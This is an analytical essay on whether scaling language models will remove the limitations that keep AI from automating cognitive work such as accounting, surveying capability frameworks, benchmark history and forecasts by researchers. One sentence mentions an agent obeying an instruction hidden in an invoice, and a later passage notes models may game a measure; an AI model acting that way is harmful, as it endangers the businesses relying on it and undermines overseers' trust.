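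The profiles published so far are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say there are large gaps in the available tests for four of the ten faculties: metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The median adult is also an awkward baseline for cognitive labour. A system above the median on all ten faculties would be more well-rounded than most people, since only about one person in a thousand would manage that if the faculties were independent. But the median adult can't do an accountant's job, so the system might not be able to either.

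The two frameworks also disagree about workarounds. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a strength, such as a huge context window, covers for a missing ability, such as long-term memory. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, however it remembers. An agent that kept excellent notes might therefore get a good memory score under DeepMind's framework and a poor one under Hendrycks's. DeepMind's approach seems more useful for judging automation, because an employer mainly cares whether an agent corrected in March still applies the correction in April. But the tests would have to run long enough to detect the failures that Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

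### Accounting at level 1

The OECD's nine capability scales also depend partly on expert judgement. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 specialists helped develop the scales, and experts estimated AI's level where no good test existed. A rating is the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably.

The OECD put the most advanced LLMs at about level 3 for language and GPT-4o at level 2 for social interaction. Models generally reached level 2 or 3 on metacognition and critical thinking. AI was mostly at level 3 for knowledge, learning and memory. Systems at that level can generalize from massive datasets but can't learn in real time, while level 4 systems learn through their interactions with the world. These ratings date from November 2024, before GPT-5, so they are weak evidence about current models.

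The OECD's level descriptions use tasks as examples, but a high rating on one scale doesn't show that AI can do those tasks. The scale for knowledge, learning and memory gives financial accounting as an example of level 1, the level of solved problems. The OECD means precise record keeping, which databases have done for decades. But language models got most of the tasks in Benchek and colleagues' accounting test at least partly wrong. Closing the books also requires an accountant to solve problems, notice what she doesn't know and get answers from colleagues, abilities that belong on other scales.

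### Where human categories fit badly

Lists like these make it harder to overlook an ability. DeepMind's taxonomy, for example, includes prospective memory (remembering to do something at the right time), which a researcher who starts from benchmarks may never think about. Common categories also let people compare very different systems. But a model's gaps need not match the categories used for human abilities.

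Psychologists can use a short test to measure a broad ability because related skills go together in people. People who write fluent essays can nearly always tell which letter is missing from "do_r". GPT-4 got full marks for writing but none for letters, partly because it takes in text as tokens, not letters. A single score also makes more sense for people than for models, because people's results on different mental tests tend to correlate. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without referring to this psychological research.

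Tests of human abilities also have no category for faults that people rarely have. Models can change their answers after a trivial edit to the question, and an agent may obey an instruction that someone has hidden in an invoice. That risk could keep a company from giving an agent access to its bank account. Kostikova and colleagues' review has topics for sensitivity to wording and for security, both of which a list of human abilities would miss.

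The human approach has a reasonable defense. Burnell and colleagues call their taxonomy a starting point and expect AI systems to develop abilities that don't fit it. They classify what a system can do rather than how it does it, so a machine can score well without thinking like a person. They also expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. The OECD adds that human abilities change little over time, while AI progress can quickly overtake a benchmark that has no human baseline.

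People are the only example of general intelligence anyone can study. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, tries to deal with this problem by asking whether every general intelligence would need each candidate, or whether humans merely happen to have it. He also wants support from at least two independent research traditions. These and his other criteria reduced 30 candidates to 23. But judgments about what is necessary still rest on argument, because there is no second example to check them against.

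The defence gives good support to the claim that these lists are good checklists, but weaker support to claims about which gaps hold back automation. Burnell and colleagues concede that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks, and they recommend also testing systems on the actual work.

### Which gaps recur

Learning and memory appear in every list in the table below. That is some evidence that the gap is real, although the lists aren't independent, since experts read the papers that reviewers count. Original insight and work that is hard to verify appear only in the expert-based lists. This is likely because both are hard to measure, which makes it difficult for researchers to publish measurements of them. If so, the literature understates both. The expert column draws on AISI's study, the AAAI panel and the OECD's interviews.

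| Limitation | Expert-based lists | Kostikova and colleagues | Akinrele and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and memory | AISI, AAAI panel, OECD interviews | Partly: long inputs, knowledge editing, catastrophic forgetting | Yes |
| Long tasks and planning | AISI, AAAI panel, OECD interviews | No separate topic | Yes, under pursuing goals |
| Reliability and false statements | AISI, OECD interviews (compounding errors) | Yes: hallucination, overconfidence | Partly, under self-monitoring |
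| Complex or social environments | AISI, OECD interviews | Partly: conversational limitations | Yes, under interacting with an environment |
| Reasoning, including causal reasoning | AAAI panel, some OECD interviewees | Yes, among the largest topics | Partly, under maintaining an internal state |
| Hard-to-verify work | AISI, OECD interviews | No separate topic | Not among the five groups |
| Original insight | AISI, OECD interviews | No separate topic | Not among the five groups |

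## The view that scaling will remove the limitations

People who expect scaling to be enough can accept nearly every gap on these lists, but they doubt that the gaps will last. They point out that larger models, longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning have overturned many earlier claims about what AI couldn't do. They also have three independent arguments for expecting today's gaps to be overcome: ability rises with computation on many tests at once, models will learn any task developers can build practice for, and engineers can work around whatever remains.

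### Claims that didn't last

*AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) collects many of the overturned claims. Around 2010, researchers proposed Winograd schemas as an alternative to the Turing test. In one of them, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the system has to say what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" reverses the answer, so the designers thought tricks with word order wouldn't work. In 2016, the best entrants in a cash-prize contest barely beat chance. Systems reached 90% by 2019, but critics suspected them of exploiting patterns in the questions, so researchers built a new set and filtered such questions out. People scored 94% on it, and a language model scored 96.1% in 2022.

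"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", which introduced a set of competition problems, predicted that AI would need new kinds of breakthroughs to reach human level on them. Scores soon rose faster than even the boldest forecasters in a prediction contest had expected, with only minor changes to how developers trained and set up their models. In early 2023 an economics professor bet that no AI would reliably get an A on his exam before 2029, and he conceded three months later.

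Karnofsky admits that some of the human baselines are rough (the one for image recognition came from two people) and that designers tend to pick tests that the AI of the time can make progress on. The record is also one-sided because it lists failed pessimistic predictions but not failed optimistic ones.

ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test from the ARC Prize foundation, is a more recent case. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, which should make the test impossible to prepare for. At least two ordinary people solved each puzzle. In ARC Prize's May 2025 paper on the test, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3.0%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% by the end of 2025. On 9 July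 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5%.

Progress in mathematics was just as fast. When Epoch AI released Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch has since replaced those problems with a corrected set of 43. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 82.93% in July 2026, or 34 of 41 private problems from the new set. In September, Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

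The changes to the problems explain little of the rise in scores. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have meant solving only about 9% of the rest.

These cases don't all support the same version of the view. Scores on MATH rose sharply with much the same methods, which is good evidence for scaling in the narrow sense. Language models did badly on ARC puzzles until developers trained them to reason at length, an advance that Chollet and colleagues rank with the transformer, the network design behind LLMs. Developers therefore beat ARC-AGI-2 by scaling a new method. That supports the view that roughly this kind of system will overcome the limitations with the help of further inventions more than the view that no inventions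 are needed.

### More computation, better scores on everything

Developers have found that a model's loss falls predictably as they add computation, data and parameters (the network's weights). The relation is approximately a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about the same proportion. A good model already predicts the easy tokens well, and much of the remaining loss comes from hard ones, such as the total at the bottom of a column of figures. To lower the loss further, the network has to get better at arithmetic, law, chess and everything else in its training text, and developers don't have to choose which skill it learns next.

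*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) adds a theoretical reason to expect large gains from scaling. Mathematicians have defined an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans accordingly. No other agent does better on average across all computable environments when simpler environments count for more. A huge network trained to predict text might approximate the part of this agent that makes predictions. But no computer can run the ideal agent itself, and Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, say the argument is neither complete nor conclusive.

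They also estimate that each year better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase in "effective compute" per year, or a thousandfold in three years. The factor of 3 comes from research, mostly many small improvements. Without it, the growth over three years would be about 53-fold, so even this argument relies on people (or AI systems) continuing to have ideas.

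None of this shows how much more work a thousandfold increase would let models do. Genewein and colleagues think abilities could grow steadily, exponentially or anything in between. Anthropic is more confident. Its June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*, claims that every capability the company can measure has followed the same curve, including vaguer ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, and adds: "We have not yet seen that curve bend." But the evidence on open-ended tasks comes from sessions by Anthropic's own programmers, and one of Anthropic's models judged which sessions succeeded.

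If one general ability drove all the scores, a strong model should do well on tests that have little in common. The Aggregate Digest's July listing mostly fits this. GPT-5.6 Sol came first of 55 models on chess puzzles, second of 38 on Tier 4 and seventh of 69 on a test of scientific programming, but 59th of 158 on a test of spotting nonsense. General ability seems to be real, but a model that has it can still have large weaknesses.

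### Practice for every job

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, made a different argument to the podcaster Patel in May 2025, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* Their argument doesn't depend on general ability continuing to rise. Douglas said that even if algorithms stopped improving, "the current suite of algorithms are sufficient to automate white collar work", provided developers had enough of the right data. Bricken thought this automation would be worth doing even if developers had to teach the model each task separately.

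The method is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, with a simulated job in place of a mathematics problem. The simulation of an accountant's job might be an invented company with a ledger, bank statements and an inbox. Software would check each attempt to close the books against correct accounts that the model can't see.

Learning from rewards only works if the model sometimes succeeds. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If the rate is one in a million, the chance is 0.1%. Douglas explained that older systems spent a long time learning nothing for this reason, whereas training on text lets a language model earn some rewards early. Larger models should therefore learn harder jobs. He also imagined training on recordings of "every screen in America", so that models would start with some knowledge of how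 people do office work.

Douglas also argued that models were so much better at programming than at, say, filing taxes because the labs had worked on programming and mathematics first. They did so because programs are easy to check and very valuable, and because AI researchers respect people who are good at those subjects. On this account, models are bad at bookkeeping mainly because few people have tried to make them good at it. When Patel asked whether a model would be able to do his taxes, Douglas essentially said yes, if someone at a lab cared.

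There is plenty of money to make someone care. *You Better Mechanize* quotes the launch statement of Mechanize, a start-up that builds such environments, which puts US wages at around $18 trillion a year. (Douglas and Patel have both invested in Mechanize, so neither is a neutral observer.)

Patel raised an objection from a paper in which researchers at Tsinghua University found that, given enough attempts, a model without reinforcement learning could solve the same problems as a model with it. Reinforcement learning might therefore only make models more likely to use abilities they already had. Douglas replied that the researchers had probably used little computation, and that reinforcement learning had taught DeepMind's systems to play Go and chess better than any person. Bricken added that choosing sensible actions reliably is much of what real work requires. An employer would prefer an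 agent that gets the accounts right the first time to one that gets them right once in a hundred attempts.

Chollet and colleagues think AGI needs new ideas, but they agree with much of this. They write that current methods can reliably automate any kind of task, "with no new science needed", if the model's training text covers the relevant knowledge and the task gives a signal that software can verify. Douglas thinks money and effort can make practically all white-collar work meet these conditions, while Chollet and colleagues think many tasks currently cost too much to prepare for.

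### Working around what is left

Developers may not have to fix every weakness inside the model. An agent can keep notes to make up for a poor memory, use a calculator, or have another agent check its work. Bricken told Patel that models can do much more sophisticated things than the average user assumes, if someone sets them up and prompts them well.

Harnesses have produced some large gains. Poetiq, an AI company, built one that has a model propose an answer to an ARC puzzle, then repeatedly check and revise it. Chollet and colleagues verified that this harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, though the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. The newer ARC-AGI-3 uses small video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the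 model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, but not harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The same distinction matters for automating jobs. If an engineer has to design a new workaround for each occupation, automation will be slow and expensive, but a good general memory system could help with all of them.

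Using several agents could reduce mistakes further, but how much depends on whether they tend to make the same ones. *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026), a forum post, gives an example in which one agent makes a mistake in 10% of cases and a second catches 90% of those mistakes, so only 1% of cases still contain one. This assumes the second agent doesn't tend to miss the same things as the first, but the post also observes that copies of a model keep converging on the same ideas. If both agents misread the same accounting rule, and this causes half of the mistakes, about 5.5% of cases would still be wrong, and adding more copies wouldn't help much.

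Genewein and colleagues expect that very large groups of AI workers could accomplish more than any one of them, as a company can accomplish more than a single employee, but say researchers poorly understand how such groups behave. Hendrycks and colleagues' warning about "capability contortions" also applies here, since notes that suffice for a day's work may not suffice after several months.

### What they predict, and by when

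Proponents differ a lot on when the limitations will disappear. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI systems overtake the best human programmers during 2027 and then speed up AI research until they are far better than people at everything. It was one plausible story rather than a consensus forecast, and some of its writers expected events to take longer.

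Mechanize's founders are much more cautious, although their business is building practice environments. In another interview with Patel, Ege Erdil expected AI to need about 30 years to do every task that people can do remotely. Tamay Besiroglu's estimate was about five years, or 20%, shorter.

| Who | Prediction | When |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas | Software agents do close to a day's work for a junior engineer | By May 2026 |
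| Douglas | Agents reliably fill out company expense reports | End of 2026 |
| Douglas | A "drop-in" white-collar worker | "Very likely" by May 2027, "almost overdetermined" by May 2030 |
| Anthropic | AI does tasks that take a person weeks, if the trend holds | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI overtakes the best programmers, then people in general (scenario) | 2027 |
| Erdil | AI does all remote work | About 2055 |

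Douglas's prediction about software has held up fairly well. According to Anthropic's essay, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour programming tasks by early 2026, although only about half the time. A drop-in worker by May 2027 looks much less likely. Such a worker would have to be dependable, and even the best models in Benchek and colleagues' accounting test rarely got the same task entirely right on every attempt. Douglas himself expected models to be imperfect at tax returns even at the end of 2026. He also admitted in 2025 that he had expected them to be somewhat better at using computers by then. Karnofsky's record doesn't include overly optimistic predictions of this kind.

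### Training towards the test

Critics object that a famous test attracts developers' effort, so a high score on it may be weak evidence of ability at other tasks. Chollet and colleagues found a sign of this when they gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model nonetheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. They concluded that its training data must contain a lot of ARC material. The private puzzles would still be new to it, but they are similar enough to the public ones for practice to help. Chollet and colleagues can't tell how much the practice helped, or whether any developer trained on ARC material on purpose.

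A commenter on *Current Limitations of LLMs* argued that once a lab targets a particular test, the model's score on it no longer predicts its other abilities as a person's score would, which undermines the case for general ability. The commenter also said that benchmarks cover only a tiny part of the range of tasks a remote worker has to handle. The post's author replied that models learn the whole category of problem that a test represents, and that there may be only a few dozen such categories.

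The results so far favour the commenter, though not decisively. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month, and the second is a low score for a model that had supposedly mastered the category. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the ARC-AGI-3 score "scandalous". Part of the gap came from the test conditions, as OpenAI's two settings showed, and Astra reached 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions two months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. But Astra did poorly on the Remote Labor Index despite a nearly perfect score on Tier 4, which is hard to explain if there are only a few broad categories.

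This objection is much weaker against Douglas and Bricken's argument, because they propose training models for jobs just as labs may have trained them for tests. If a year of work can raise models' scores from 3% to over 90% on puzzles meant to resist preparation, a year of work on accounting might greatly improve their accounting too. The argument still depends on the training carrying over from simulated companies to real ones, which have more irregular ledgers and less cooperative suppliers.

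### Whether the next limitation is like the last ones

Suppose ten claims about AI's limits have all turned out wrong. A simple statistical rule, which adds one to the number of wrong claims and two to the total, gives an eleven-in-twelve chance that the next claim is wrong too. The rule only works if the next limitation resembles the earlier ones, but today's limitations are those that remain after years of scaling. If scaling fixes some kinds of problem and not others, the kinds it doesn't fix will make up a growing share of what remains.

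The overturned claims concerned Winograd schemas, MATH, ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, which all consist of self-contained problems with known answers. Success on them is weak evidence that a model can learn a role over several months, or choose a strategy whose results nobody will see for years. Proponents can fairly reply that critics thought the earlier tests were special too, believing that Winograd schemas required real understanding and that nobody could prepare for ARC.

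Anthropic takes this objection seriously for "research taste", the judgement of which problems are worth working on. Its essay says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's methods can produce this judgement, but suggests that models may acquire it as they acquired the ability to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles, which they once lacked. As early evidence, Anthropic reports that models' suggestions for the next step in a research session beat the human's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% in November. However, it deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone off course. When the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

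### What would count against the view

Anthropic describes a future in which its exponential curves flatten and more computation and data turn out not to produce great research judgement. It would count against scaling if effective compute grew a hundredfold and models still made little progress on new tests that developers hadn't had time to train for. A flat curve alone wouldn't show that scaling fails to produce such judgement, because developers might have run short of chips or electricity.

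Douglas and Bricken's argument is harder to refute, because they can put any failure down to missing data or a lack of interest from developers. Refuting it would take failure at a job that developers clearly cared about and had built plenty of practice tasks for, since failure at an occupation that no lab had tried to automate would prove much less. Accounting could become such a job. The test should use real companies' books that weren't in the training data, and count a month as a success only if an agent closes the books without anyone having to redo its work. If agents still failed for most months in May 2030, after several years of serious effort, Douglas and Bricken's "almost overdetermined" would have been badly wrong.

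## The views that scaling will not be enough

People who doubt that scaling will be enough disagree about what is missing. Some think an LLM is a good start but needs another component, usually a way to keep learning or to learn from far fewer examples. Others think predicting text is the wrong foundation, whatever developers add to it. A third group looks mainly at workplaces, and expects unwritten knowledge, scattered information, legal responsibility and slow organisations to hold back automation even as models improve. These views lead to different forecasts. If only a component is missing, somebody could invent it next year and progress would jump, but a company with slow procedures will be slow to adopt even a very good model.

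### A missing component

Patel (2025) made a widely read version of this argument in June 2025. By his own estimate, he had spent over a hundred hours building LLM tools for his podcast to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these short, purely verbal tasks. He complained that the models never got better, while his human editors noticed what the audience liked and improved by themselves. Users can only rewrite the instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and handing written notes to the next one.

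Models do adapt within a session. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its next suggestions could be good, but the improvement vanished when the session ended. Summaries of a session preserve only part of what the model learned. Claude Code, a programming agent, often undid an earlier change that had improved the code because the summary left out the reason for it.

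Patel therefore rejected Bricken's claim that white-collar automation would come within five years even if AI progress stalled. If it did stall, he expected less than 25% of white-collar employment to disappear. He gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and the same odds that it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the essay that the gap is a matter of degree. People at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. He also doubted that learning was the main obstacle for most useful tasks, because programming agents still did worse than people who had only three hours, too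 little time for learning on the job to matter much. That argument is weaker now that agents can complete some programming tasks that take people 12 hours, because learning on the job should matter more in longer tasks.

Patel later described the problem as one of data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio is somewhere between a hundred thousand and a million. Larger networks need less data, so one might hope that scale would close this gap, but Patel argues that it can't. The argument uses a formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted to text training in 2022:

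loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E*, *A* and *B* are constants. If a developer divides computation optimally between parameters and data, the parameter term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large network would eliminate the parameter term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its original size without raising the loss. The developer could then cut the data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5 (Patel says about 10), which is far less than a factor of a hundred thousand.

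This is a strong argument that adding parameters alone won't close the gap. It applies less to what a model can learn from a few examples within a session, which the formula doesn't measure. Developers can also afford inefficient training, since they train a model once and spread the cost over billions of uses.

Inefficient learning matters more when there are few chances to practise. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, Patel uses this to explain why models had improved much more slowly at using computers than at programming, even though it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a website. He thinks fast progress requires a task to be repeatable as well as checkable. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same programming task in identical sandboxes, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that kept trying the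 same checkout. Developers can build imitation websites, although this currently takes a lot of labour, but nobody can build an imitation of a court case or an election good enough to practise on thousands of times.

Many office tasks are also too small to justify any special training. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. But the lab would need one training run for the way it prepares its slides and another for the next small task, while a new colleague would learn both from a few remarks. Patel adds that AI labs wouldn't pay specialists to teach models Excel if they expected models to learn it on the job soon. This is suggestive at best because, as he concedes, it may be cheaper to teach models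 a common program once.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was at least a decade away and that companies were exaggerating what agents could do (Fortune, 2025). According to Willison, a software developer, Karpathy used "agent" to mean something like an employee or intern. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, summarised Karpathy's reasons as insufficient intelligence and context.

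Karpathy underestimated how soon agents would be useful to programmers. He later said that programming agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025, as The Decoder reported. That month, the share of his code that he wrote himself fell from 80% to 20%, and by March 2026 he had hardly typed a line since, according to Fortune (2026). His forecast for AGI may still be right, because an agent that writes code under his supervision isn't the employee he had described.

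Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, now runs a company called Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at it, but has a less impressive career than a friend who practised for 100. His company would benefit if ideas mattered more than computing power, since it has much less computing power than its largest rivals.

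The results of 2026 partly support him. Astra is nearly perfect at mathematics but weak at freelance work, which makes it look a lot like the first student. But models have also improved at unfamiliar problems. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3's video games than GPT-5.6 Sol had two months earlier, so poor generalization isn't a fixed property of LLMs.

Anthropic's leaders were more optimistic about learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed, and that Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In late November 2026, Patel still said that models lacked basic learning abilities and that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor.

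This view would be less plausible if an agent with fixed weights, a long context window and good notes became as useful as a human editor after six months in the job. If an agent instead became that useful because a lab had found a way to update its weights from daily work, Patel would have been right that something was missing, even if he had misjudged how long it would take to find.

### Whether AI could invent the missing component

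Patel has changed his forecast much more than his diagnosis. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover the algorithm for AGI. By November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because AI would automate AI research first.

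Progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. OpenAI had announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, and Patel noted that AI had managed this without being good at asking new questions. He thinks AI research needs that skill even less, because mathematicians want to understand things, while a lab only needs a recipe that trains a better model, whether or not anyone can explain it. METR also spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, though the data aren't public.

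Cindy Wu objects that most of the difficulty lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel replies that good measures exist, such as the loss on text the model hasn't seen or how quickly it masters a new video game. These measures would probably help with data efficiency, but they seem less adequate for learning a job, because a researcher may have to wait six months to find out whether an agent is still improving after six months at a company.

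Other critics doubt that the speed-up will build on itself. Ramez Naam, whose arguments Noahpinion summarises, points out that AI automates only short stretches of research and that each further gain takes more money and computation. Patel reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

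If Patel's new forecast comes true, it will show that scaling produced a system that could invent what was missing, not that scaling today's methods was enough. The distinction may not matter much to employers, since both routes lead to automation at about the same time.

### A different foundation

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts how the world will change and how the system's own actions will affect it. In a 2022 paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", he proposed a system that would learn largely by observation, including from video, which is much harder to predict than text. A network can assign a probability to every possible next token, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree,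 isn't worth predicting. LeCun therefore wants the network to predict an abstract summary of the next scene. The system could then compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover each game's rules. That is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that LLMs can't learn how an unfamiliar environment works, although small games have far fewer rules than a city street or an office. Models' weaknesses in visual projects and robotics fit LeCun's view better. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, while AI still can't do complex, open-ended physical tasks after millions of hours of recorded demonstrations. But robotics matters less for automating cognitive work than it does to LeCun. An accountant, for example, works mostly with text and numbers, so a system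 with a poor grasp of physics might still automate most cognitive labour.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods which exploit more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Yet he objects to the source of LLMs' knowledge, because a network that learns to predict text imitates people instead of finding out what happens when it acts. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data, which models generate for training, "a big mistake". They reason that the world is vastly more complicated than any simulation, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations.

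Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards answers part of this complaint, since a model learns from the results of its own attempts. It also uses a lot of synthetic data, apparently with success. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that a model can generate many mathematics problems and keep the ones whose answers check out. After the past year's results in mathematics, "a big mistake" is therefore hard to defend as a general verdict. Sutton's argument holds up better for workplaces, where a simulation can leave out ordinary problems such as a supplier who is on holiday and doesn't reply. He now says that LLMs are about a quarter of intelligence, which puts him closer than his reputation suggests to people who want to add a component.

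Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for nearly 30 years that neural networks fail when a problem differs from their training data. In October 2025 he listed recent evidence in *Game over. AGI is not imminent*. He wrote that Apple researchers had found the same weakness in reasoning models, that GPT-5 had disappointed, that Sutton had endorsed his criticisms, that Karpathy had said agents weren't close, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had criticised an OpenAI researcher's exaggerated claims about mathematics.

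Two of these five items were soon out of date. Karpathy handed his programming to agents two months later, and AI later produced hundreds of results in mathematics that Patel describes as important. Marcus was right about the specific claims Hassabis criticised, but they were a poor guide to the following year. The Apple result bears more directly on Marcus's main argument because it concerns a kind of failure rather than the mood among experts.

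It is surprisingly hard to tell whether that failure persists. Models' rapid progress on ARC-AGI-2, where every puzzle has a new rule, seems to refute Marcus, but Gemini's unprompted use of ARC's colour code suggests that its training data included plenty of similar puzzles. The low first scores on ARC-AGI-3 fit his account well, and so does the rapid improvement afterwards, if developers had trained their models on similar games. Outsiders who can't inspect the training data can explain nearly any result this way, so high scores on established tests won't show whether the failure persists.

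A fairer test would use a new type of problem that developers first saw on the day of release. If models did about as well as people on several such tests as soon as the tests were released, that would count against Marcus's view. Sutton's view would be challenged if an agent that had practised only in simulated companies could cope with real ones as conditions changed. LeCun's position would look much weaker if a system trained mainly on text could plan well in complicated, unfamiliar visual environments.

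### Obstacles in the work itself

In Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, Steve Newman started from jobs instead of models. He consulted people from AI labs, universities and companies, and listed what AI would struggle with. One example was planning a child's summer activities, which involves tracking ages, dates and places at camps, asking other families about their holidays, following up with those who don't reply, and knowing which assumptions to check. Another was the work of a support specialist at a software company, who has to keep learning about new bugs and judge when a problem is worth a colleague's time. Much of the information needed is in old emails or in somebody's head.

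Newman's contributors mostly blamed these difficulties on missing abilities, especially learning and memory, which they expected to require significant changes in how models work, so his essay also supports the idea of a missing component. It adds evidence of how much of a job consists of finding information and dealing with people. The essay opens with another writer's joke that AI may solve the Riemann hypothesis before it can reliably plan a weekend trip. The joke's point has held up so far, since OpenAI has announced a solution to a different Millennium Prize problem but Patel still employs a video editor.

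Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on institutions. Their 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", compares AI to electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors until long after good ones existed, because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to need similar changes before AI transforms them, and to move especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. In his conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan says this framework applies unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. That exception makes the framework hard to refute, since its defenders could call any sudden change a discontinuity. He also claims, more boldly, that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

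In December 2025, Patel dismissed slow adoption as an excuse. He argued that companies hire people all the time, even though it's hard to tell good candidates from bad ones. An AI with human abilities would be much easier to take on, he said, because it could read all of a company's messages within minutes and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself. He also repeated the researcher Steven Byrnes's question of how skilled immigrants fit into an economy straight away if integration is so slow.

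The comparison with immigrants is a good reply to claims about unwritten knowledge, because an immigrant also starts out not knowing how the office works, and learns. It's less persuasive on accountability. A human accountant can sign the accounts and lose her licence if she lies, and her employer has a fairly good idea of the mistakes she might make. A company that gives an AI agent the same authority has to decide who is responsible for what the agent does.

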